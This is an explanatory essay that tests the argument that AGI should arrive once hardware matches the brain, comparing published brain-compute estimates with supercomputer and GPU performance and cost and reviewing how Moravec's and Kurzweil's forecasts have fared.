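# The objection that supercomputers already outpace the brain, yet there is no artificial general intelligence

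## Do today's computers exceed the human brain?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a human can, though some definitions are much more demanding than others. For several decades, researchers have tried to forecast its arrival by estimating how much computing the human brain does and how fast computers are improving. They expect human-level AI at about the time computers match the brain. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, who both expected human-level AI in the first half of this century.

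Grace (2015) laid out the reasoning behind such forecasts for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Grace asked what would happen, if the brain is something like an impressive computer, once large projects could afford as much computation as a brain uses. The brain may run on simple algorithmic ideas, in which case somebody with enough hardware would soon build its equal with a modest effort at the software. Or it may depend on algorithmic secrets too deep for any realistic amount of hardware to make up for not knowing them. Grace placed most possibilities between these extremes, which still makes the arrival of brain-level hardware a "disproportionately likely time" for human-level AI to appear.

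The objection to this reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Computers have already matched the processing power of the human brain.
2. There is no AGI.
3. The argument that AGI arrives at about the time hardware matches the brain therefore fails.

Testing the claim about processing power means comparing the machine's speed with the brain's, usually in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The machine's speed is easy to find. The November list of TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, puts LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, first at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

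Nobody can run the same test on a brain, so researchers infer its computing power from anatomy, energy use or the performance of programs that do similar jobs. The estimates gathered in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* span sixteen orders of magnitude, from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. AI Impacts did not review them all and thought some were not credible on their face.

### Scaling up from the retina

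Moravec started from a piece of nervous tissue whose work engineers could already imitate. The retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, sends its output to the brain through about a million fibers. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, took each fiber to report an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and took the retina to process about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. The estimate follows by multiplication:

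- 100 instructions × 1 million detections = 100 million instructions per image.
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, an older measure of computer speed).
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the size of the brain relative to the retina = 100 million MIPS.

Using a formula that relates the two measures in real computers, Grace converted this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

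The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the factor of 100,000, which compares the size of the brain with that of the retina. By his counts, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would give 1 million MIPS for the whole brain, and the most powerful supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million.

Moravec's figure for the retina, on the other hand, may be much too low. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) that the retina does more than find edges and movement. It also does things such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these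 networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave these numbers little weight, since such networks may do far more arithmetic than the job requires.

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. That is 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a brain cell by cell.

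### Matching the brain and copying it

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from this difference between matching what the brain does and reproducing its parts. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second is for "functional emulation", meaning equal performance. Eric Drexler, an engineer, compared narrow AI programs with the brain regions that do similar tasks and arrived at less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

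In a 2008 study of whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to simulate a particular brain. The estimate depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A model of neurons and the signals they send one another needs about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Adding the electrical behavior within the cells raises this to 10²², and adding their chemistry raises it to 10²⁵. Participants in their workshop considered these three levels of detail the most plausible.

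Simulating a device in fine detail can take far more computation than the device itself performs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, illustrates this with the V100, an Nvidia processor used for AI. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but simulating it transistor by transistor would take many more. A forecast of AGI depends on the computation needed to match the brain's performance, so the highest estimates, which assume the brain is simulated in fine detail, have little bearing on the objection unless that detail turns out to be indispensable.

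Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt to estimate that cost. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

The method Carlsmith trusted most is to count signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and he took a typical neuron to fire between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second across all synapses. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He assumed that this range also covers learning and that the brain's slower chemical signals add little. He regarded the amount of computation needed for learning as one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate.

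Another method resembles Moravec's but starts from the visual cortex. A program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do needs 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the human pace of ten images per second. In his middle case, Carlsmith, who described his inputs as "very made-up", assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times more computation and that the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

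Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computation, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The limit is not strict, because the brain's operations need not erase bits in the same way. Carlsmith's last method, which he discussed only briefly and AI Impacts relied on, infers computation from the rate at which the brain moves information around.

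Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary. These are estimates of what would suffice, and the true minimum could be lower. The science behind them is also limited. For example, the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

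The table sets the main estimates against LineShine.

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | LineShine compared with one brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina method, as Grace converted it | 3 × 10¹³ | about 73,000 times as fast |
| Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | about 2,200 times as fast |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | about 220 times as fast |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: neurons and their signals | 10¹⁸ | about twice as fast |
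| Carlsmith: under 10% chance that more is needed | 10²¹ | about 450 times too slow |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: electrical detail | 10²² | about 4,500 times too slow |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: chemical detail | 10²⁵ | about 4.5 million times too slow |

The fastest supercomputer therefore exceeds most estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance, and falls far short only if AI has to imitate the inner workings of cells. On Carlsmith's odds, LineShine probably outpaces the brain, as the objection claims, though there is a real chance that it doesn't. The claim was probably already true in 2020, when Japan's Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, some 400 times Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵.

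### Brain-level computing at a human price

Fugaku cost about $1 billion. Spread over three years of constant use, that is about $38,000 an hour, which few employers would pay for one person's work. Pointing to the world's largest computer therefore does little to refute a forecast that hardware will bring AGI once it becomes affordable. AI Impacts defined "human-level hardware" as hardware that does as many computations per second as a brain at no greater cost than a human.

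AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares the brain with computers by how fast they move information internally. The unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS), and the standard computer test times a search through a large random network of points and links. For the brain, each signal that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed link. The brain has 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 signals per second, so it performs an estimated 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best computer on the test at the time reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, near the bottom of that range. Brain-scale communication then cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, and AI Impacts expected the price to fall to $100 an hour within about seven to thirteen years.

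This approach counts signals, which is easier than counting operations because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. Converting TEPS to FLOP/s requires assuming that the ratio between them is the same in brains as in computers. The ratio was fairly constant across eight supercomputers that AI Impacts compared. If brains share it, the human brain performs about 0.9–34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether they do.

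AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) turns this range into a date. It takes human labor to cost about $100 an hour. Computing hardware lasts around three years, and three years of round-the-clock work at that wage come to $2.6 million, which is the budget for one artificial brain. The calculation then needs three quantities:

- H, the performance per dollar of human-level hardware, is the brain's FLOP/s divided by $2.6 million, or 0.4–13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.
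- C, the performance per dollar of cheap hardware in 2017, is 0.3–30 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar.
- R, the factor by which performance per dollar grows each year, is 1.16 to 1.78. The low value reflects recent progress at its slowest, a factor of ten in 16 years, and the high value reflects the longer-run trend, a factor of ten in four.

The time until human-level hardware is T = log_R(H/C), the number of years of growth at rate R needed to get from C to H. At the slow growth rate, the most favorable combination, a low estimate of the brain's computing power and cheap hardware, gives −14 years, meaning human-level hardware arrived in about 2003. The least favorable combination gives 41 years, or 2058. At the fast rate, even the least favorable combination takes only about ten and a half years, which would be 2028.

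AI Impacts repeated the calculation with full probability distributions and got a chance of around 20–40% that human-level hardware already existed by 2017. It settled on 30%, with 45% for arrival between then and 2040 and 25% for later. It thought hardware had probably not reached the human level yet, because it required the machine to cost no more than a person.

Hardware has since become cheaper. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020 and delivered up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The $2.6 million budget would have bought 260 of them, for a combined total of up to 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is 26 times Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ for the brain, and near the bottom of AI Impacts' range. If prices kept falling only at the slow recent rate, a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years, the same money would buy two to four times as much computing power in 2026. This would be around the middle of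 AI Impacts' range on a logarithmic scale. On these assumptions, the probability that human-level hardware has arrived is now closer to 50% than to 30%.

Rental prices for a later chip give a similar result. In 2023, eight of Nvidia's A100 processors rented for under $10 an hour, so an hourly human wage of $100 would have covered the rent of at least 80. Nvidia rates each at about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so 80 would total about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

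However, these chip speeds are not directly comparable with LineShine's, because the TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, while the headline speeds of AI chips are for 16-bit numbers, which are less precise and quicker to process. In 64-bit arithmetic, a V100 performs only about 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and the 260 chips would total about 2 × 10¹⁵. That is still twice Carlsmith's figure, but below AI Impacts' range. The 16-bit speeds are probably the fairer basis for comparison, because AI systems run well at that precision and signals in the brain are noisy.

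### Is FLOP/s the right measure?

All of these comparisons treat arithmetic as the limiting factor, but a computer must also store data and deliver it to its processors, which sit idle while they wait. Carlsmith assumed adequate memory and communication, and warned that his estimates therefore cannot show which actual computers could match a person. He cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much, so he had to regenerate the connections at every step. LineShine reached only 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of its headline speed, on a second TOP500 benchmark that depends more heavily on memory access. That is still equivalent to 22 brains if matching one takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only about 2% of a brain if it takes 10¹⁸.

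Researchers disagree about how much this matters for AGI. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer of that year, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He set a high standard, requiring that the system be able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumed that developers had already spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. His estimate covers only running the system, and training it may take far more computing power.

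Byrnes began with Carlsmith's count of signals, reduced it to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ per second, and assumed one FLOP for each. He argued that even this estimate is too high. A laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. Similarly, a programmer who understood the brain's methods would not need to simulate neurons. Byrnes guessed that this might save a factor of 100, but did not justify the number. He concluded that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound, which is slightly above the graphics card's 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

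Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read through 100 times per second. In June 2024 he conceded that 100 gigabytes was a safer limit, because some people have exceptional memories. Kim Peek, for example, reportedly knew thousands of books almost by heart. That much information would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the card, and reading through it would take ten times as long. Byrnes did not change his odds, saying he had already allowed for such errors.

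A commenter on the post replied that the card's speed is misleading. Graphics processors reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s only on dense matrix multiplication, which uses every number in a large grid. The brain's network is sparse, meaning that most possible connections between neurons do not exist. Most of the operations a graphics processor performed to run such a network would be multiplications by zero, and the commenter put the real requirement at about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Memory would also be a bottleneck. The network needs about one byte of data per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and the card delivers 10¹², so by that measure it would take 100 cards to run one brain.

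Byrnes and the commenter disagree about whether an AGI would need a network shaped like the brain's. The commenter held that a circuit that runs efficiently is never compact, so the brain's vast number of synapses serves a purpose that would be lost if the network were compressed. Byrnes answered with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By his rough estimate, it uses about a tenth as many operations as the brain's language areas use for a comparable piece of thinking, which suggests that the brain's layout does not save computation. The commenter redid the estimate with different assumptions and found the number of operations about equal, within the margin of error. Neither estimate settles the question, because GPT-3 could do much less than a person.

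The outcome of this dispute matters less to the objection's claim about hardware than the gap between one card and a hundred suggests. AI Impacts' budget of $2.6 million would cover a hundred cards at just under $26,000 each, many times the price of a gaming card.

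## Did forecasts based on hardware fail?

Most hardware-based forecasts contain two dates, one for when computers will match the brain and another for when human-level AI will arrive, and a forecaster can get one right and the other wrong. People who raise the objection treat these forecasts as failures, but if the hardware comes late, a missed date for AI is little evidence about whether hardware was the obstacle.

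### Moravec's three forecasts

The oldest and clearest failure is the forecast in Moravec (1976), *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he revised in 1978. Moravec argued that AI researchers' machines were 100,000 to a million times too slow. He based this on human vision, which he estimated performs 10,000 simple operations per second, each on a whole image of a million points. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He thought engineers could close a million-fold gap in ten years and that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade".

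Neither the hardware nor the AI came on time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his ten-year schedule had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo program, and that by the end of the 1970s it was clear there would be none. Supercomputers were performing a trillion operations per second, about a million times the speed of those laboratory machines, only by the late 1990s, according to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

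AI researchers had far less computing power. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers became much cheaper, but budgets shrank just as fast, and researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. So the 1978 forecast failed badly, but its failure can't show what happens once AI researchers have brain-level hardware, because they didn't have it.

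Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, allowed much more time. He estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, $10 million supercomputers would reach that speed before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers would reach it by 2030.

Readers disagree about when Moravec expected the AI itself. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used Moravec's book as his first example of a forecasting method that he says never works. He wrote a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec predicts "strong AI", an older term for human-level AI, for about 2010.

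In the comments, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, called this uncharitable and read the book as pointing to some time between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Others cited the section heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that Moravec had dated only the arrival of cheap hardware, in the 2020s, and had not committed to how long it would take to turn that hardware into AI. Yudkowsky replied that this was Moravec's argument in 1998, which Moravec may have updated after seeing ten more years pass.

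The wording of the 1988 book favors Yudkowsky's critics. Its 2010 date is for a supercomputer, and its opening gives a later date for AI, 2038, in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1988): "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." In 1998 Moravec explicitly rejected the idea that the first machine with enough computing power would produce AI whatever its price. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available for less. Yudkowsky's reading still has some logic, because if AI lacks only computing power, that first machine should be enough.

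In a footnote to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky credits Moravec's hardware forecast, saying that supercomputers reached 10 trillion operations per second in 2008. They had passed that speed by June 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator ran at 35.86 trillion FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*. The previous leader, ASCI White, had a theoretical peak of 12.3 trillion FLOP/s, but TOP500's *November 2002* (2002) lists its measured speed as 7.2 trillion.

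Moravec's milestone also had a price limit of $10 million. Researchers at Virginia Tech met it in 2003 by linking 1,100 Apple computers. TOP500 ranked their machine third in the world that November, at 10.28 trillion FLOP/s, and GCN (2004), a trade publication, put its cost at $5.2 million. In 2008, according to TOP500's *June 2008* (2008), IBM's Roadrunner became the first machine to pass a quadrillion FLOP/s, which is a hundred times Moravec's threshold.

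The $1,000 computer probably arrived early too. At the prices AI Impacts used for 2017, $1,000 bought between 0.3 and 30 trillion FLOP/s, so the best-value hardware had already passed 10 trillion, thirteen years before the deadline.

By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, to 100 million MIPS. He had scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger. He expected $1,000 machines of this power in the 2020s. By Grace's conversion, that power is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which the best-value hardware of 2017 just reached. He also predicted that supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade, but that nobody was likely to use them to build an artificial human. The existence of supercomputers faster than the brain, without AGI, in the years after 2008 therefore matches his forecast.

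Moravec expected the AI much later than the hardware. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robot brains to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050. This protects the forecast from the objection, but in about twenty years he had moved his date for human-level machines from perhaps the 1980s to the middle of the 21st century. His record is good evidence that he could extrapolate the price of computing, and much weaker evidence that he could predict when AI would arrive.

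### Kurzweil's early hardware and fixed date

Since 1999, Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his predicted date for human-level AI, but his predicted dates for cheap hardware have been too early.

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 device would match the brain, which he then put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compared this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and reached about 11 trillion FLOP/s. An ordinary desktop is a poor test, since graphics processors do far more calculations per dollar. But even at the best price in AI Impacts' range for 2017, $6,000 (about $4,000 in 1999 dollars) bought only 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly a hundredth of what Kurzweil predicted.

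Kurzweil's next date was also wrong. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) predicted that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing in 2023, according to *Ray Kurzweil* (2004), another blog post, from A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way. The gaming card that Byrnes considered, also from 2023, runs at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of even Kurzweil's later, lower estimate of 10¹⁶ for the brain.

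In 2005 Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, and he expected brain research to supply the software in time. He chose the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart, and bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass it by 2029, which is still three years away. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules.

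If a machine passes by then, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, but his reasoning will look worse. He expected cheap brain-level hardware to come first, and by his own estimate of the brain's computing power, that hardware is behind schedule.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil maintains that progress has kept to his schedule, but his own scoring may be unreliable. For *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh had volunteers assess the predictions in his 1999 book. The predictions turned out to be surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

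Armstrong and colleagues also found that predicted dates for AI in general were "all over the map", with no visible difference between experts and non-experts. That spread matters for the charge that hardware-based forecasts are discredited. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that a method's record means little until someone compares it with an alternative's, and thought hardware-based forecasts had done relatively well.

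The table separates the two kinds of date.

| Forecast | Date for the hardware | Date for the AI | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | Within ten years | Perhaps the 1980s | Missed both |
| Moravec, 1988 | Before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 | About 2028 on most readings; robots common by 2038 | $10 million machine in 2003; $1,000 machine probably early; AI not yet due |
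| Moravec, 1998–1999 | 2020s for $1,000 | By 2050 | Hardware roughly on time; AI not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2019 for $4,000 | 2029 | Missed the hardware date; AI not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2023 for $1,000 | 2029 | Missed the hardware date; AI not yet due |

Only the 1978 forecast has clearly failed on AI. On Yudkowsky's reading, the 1988 forecast would be a second failure.

### Is there still no AGI?

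The objection also assumes that AGI does not exist, and whether that is true in December 2026 depends heavily on the definition. In 1988, Moravec forecast robots that would reason far better than people and see and move roughly as well as people do. Such robots are not common today, so the premise is true by this standard. But a system could do the full range of human cognitive work on a computer and still not meet it.

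Kurzweil's standard is a strict Turing test, which requires no body but would require a machine to hide its abilities. He points out that a judge would recognize the machine as soon as it solved any math problem instantly. He therefore expects AI to be far beyond the best humans in most fields by the time it passes. In 2024 he described passing bar exams, diagnosing cancer and turning plain instructions into computer code as steps toward general intelligence, but did not claim that AI had reached it.

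The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought in January 2026 that AGI was still to come. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he complained that AGI had become a term of hype and that the traditional Turing test could not reliably detect it. He proposed a new version, the Turing-AGI Test, to judge claims that somebody had built AGI. If he is right about the old test, people would still argue about whether AGI exists even if Kurzweil won in 2029.

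Part of the difficulty is that AI's abilities are so uneven. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year in game play, logistics, video, game design and math. In one, the forecaster gave a chance of about 80% that AI would match a typical ten-year-old at Pokémon, or at a similarly hard video game, without special training for it. In August, the same forecaster delegated much of the scoring of the predictions to two AI models, Fable and Sol. Checking forecasts in five fields is a job for a skilled analyst, and few people would have thought it easier than a children's game.

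Forecasters expect an AI to pass the stricter tests soon. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, about Kurzweil's bet. In October 2025 they gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass by the deadline. On related questions, they expected an AI to pass a long, adversarial Turing test in about May 2029 and gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. These forecasts are more than a year old and come from people who choose to forecast on the site, who may be more interested in AI than most experts are.

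The premise that AGI does not exist therefore holds on strict definitions, including those of Moravec and Kurzweil, and is open to dispute on looser ones. It may soon be false even on the strict definitions. If AGI arrives within a few years, the forecasts that pointed to 2028 or 2029 will look accurate.

### How much does the absence of AGI prove?

If AGI does not yet exist, how strongly its absence counts against hardware-based forecasting depends on how likely it is that computers have passed the threshold. A simple Bayesian calculation, which revises a probability in light of evidence, shows this with an illustrative starting probability.

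If there is a 50% chance that hardware alone decides when AGI comes, then in 100 of 200 possible worlds, AGI appears as soon as computers pass the threshold. In the other 100, something else is holding AI back, and AGI would not exist yet whether or not computers have passed it. We can put the chance that they have passed it at 30%, which was AI Impacts' figure for human-level hardware in 2017.

- In the 100 worlds where hardware decides, 30 already have AGI and 70 do not.
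- In the other 100 worlds, none has AGI.
- That leaves 170 worlds without AGI. Hardware decides in 70 of them, or about 41%.

The absence of AGI has lowered the probability modestly, from 50% to 41%. If there were a 95% chance that we had already passed the threshold, only 5 of the first 100 worlds would lack AGI, and the probability would drop to 5 in 105, or about 5%. With a 50% chance, which is closer to the odds for affordable hardware today, it would drop to about 33%.

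In general, if p is the chance that computers have passed the threshold, the new probability is (1 − p) / (2 − p).

Much of the disagreement over the objection comes from the choice of p. Someone who counts any supercomputer and trusts the lower estimates of the brain's computing power might well choose 95%. This lowers the probability of one theory to 5%, namely that AGI arrives with the first sufficiently fast machine at any price. Moravec did not hold that theory. If the hardware also has to be affordable, p is much lower and the absence of AGI is weaker evidence.

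The calculation also assumes that if hardware is the deciding factor, AGI arrives as soon as computers pass the threshold. Suppose instead that developers still need time to write the software, and that even if both conditions hold, there is only a 50% chance they have finished. With p at 95%, the probability that hardware is the deciding factor then falls to about 34% instead of 5%. A forecaster can defend almost any hardware theory by allowing a long enough delay, but this makes the theory less useful for predicting when AGI will come.

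The absence of AGI is also evidence about how much computing the brain does. In the first example, computers have passed the threshold in 30 of the 170 worlds without AGI, so the chance that they have passed it falls from 30% to about 18%. Someone with strong reasons to believe that hardware determines when AGI arrives could reasonably conclude that the brain does more computing than the estimates suggest.

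AI Impacts reasoned from its own figures that if hardware matters much more than software, human-level AI should arrive within the next several decades or should possibly have arrived already. It counted the absence of human-level AI as "some evidence" against hardware being so important. It still thought its calculations made human-level AI likely to come sooner than one might otherwise have expected.

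## What is needed besides fast hardware?

The usual reply to the objection is that AGI needs other things besides a machine as fast as the brain. AI researchers must have access to the machine and know what program to run on it. With today's methods, they must also train the program, which can take far more computation than running it. These requirements could explain why fast supercomputers have not produced AGI, but they also raise the question of whether anyone can use a hardware trend to predict when AGI will arrive.

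### Who gets to use the computers

In 1998, Moravec blamed a lack of access to supercomputers, which cost too much to use for imitating one human. Chess was the main public exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Moravec calculated that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the power of a 3-million-MIPS computer when it played chess, a thirtieth of his estimate for the whole brain.

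The economist Robin Hanson questioned this explanation in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the best computer that any AI researcher has. If it depends on the typical computer, he argued, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed up research. If it depends on the best one, Moravec needed to show how powerful that computer was between 1960 and 1990.

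Moravec answered that nearly all supercomputers were in nuclear weapons laboratories or used to break codes. Moving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have given each of those sites 100 times the power, an advantage of about seven years. He thought the political backlash would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the few who remained would still have made faster progress.

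A few AI laboratories got unusual machines but benefited little from them. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

Hanson also suspected that Moravec had picked favorable examples. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because computer speed limited progress there. They worked on problems where they thought the amount of knowledge in a program limited progress, and faster hardware might not help with those.

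Moravec replied that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" by imitating only conscious thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would help anyone acquire that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore." He still thought that, under the conditions of the time, computing power determined how fast the field advanced.

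He then worked out an example in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The budget stays the same while the number of researchers falls.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year AI could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | 19 |
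| 125 | 8 workstations | 17 |
| 10 | 100 workstations | 14 |

Moravec did not believe the last row. He thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error in 14 years, because many discoveries depend on luck. Hanson said the example needed a "production function," a formula for how quickly a given number of researchers with given computers make successful discoveries. He noted that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the day the hardware became cheap enough, and then hire millions of people.

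Economists now write such formulas for AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model better algorithms as the product of researchers, computing power for experiments, and help from AI itself. How far computing power can replace researchers is still unknown. They cite one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive, and suggest asking laboratory managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

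Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Finding out what works takes a lot of hardware, so a laboratory short of computing power will probably also learn more slowly.

Lack of access is now a much weaker explanation for the absence of AGI. When another commentator, David Villa, suggested in 1998 that human-level AI would be worth a $20 million computer, Moravec replied that the project would cost hundreds of millions and that hardly anyone expected it to pay off. He thought commercial competition might eventually change that, and it has. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computing.

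### Knowing what to run

Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, told Moravec in the same exchange that speed was "just one necessary condition." He wrote that Japan's fifth-generation computer project had emphasized how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and that not much came of it. Moravec answered that most AI researchers still underrated scale. A human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. By his estimate, AI researchers' computers had fallen short of the brain by a factor of a hundred million.

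Yudkowsky's criticism in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* goes further than Duch's. He argues that the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which forecasters can plot on a graph;
- how much people know about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to measure;
- how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge, about which almost nothing is known.

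The computing power needed to build AGI falls as knowledge grows, while the computing power available rises. AGI becomes possible when the two meet, so predicting when that will happen requires estimating both. Moravec used the brain's computing power as a fixed value for the requirement. Yudkowsky was confident that a sufficiently skilled builder could make AGI with less computing power than the brain uses, but he objected that the brain's figure cannot show how much builders with today's knowledge would need.

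Yudkowsky argued against inferring AGI's computing needs from the brain's by applying the same reasoning to energy. Nobody would conclude from the brain's 20 watts that AGI should use the same amount of power, or that it would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with that much. Brains and computers use energy in very different ways, and he expects them to use computation just as differently.

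The comparison is a little unfair to Moravec, who had evidence linking computing power to ability. He reported that robot vision programs could track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow complex gray patterns with 10 and follow roads with 100. Nobody could make a similar list for watts, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Moravec's list shows that more computing power makes more abilities possible, but it doesn't show how much AGI needs, because it stops at skills far below general intelligence.

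Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, defended hardware-based forecasting in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He agreed that progress also takes research labor and time. But computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and research labor by only a few, so he thought forecasts should give computing power the most attention. He also argued that computing power drives much of the progress in software, because researchers with more of it can run more experiments and have more reason to develop algorithms that work best at large scale.

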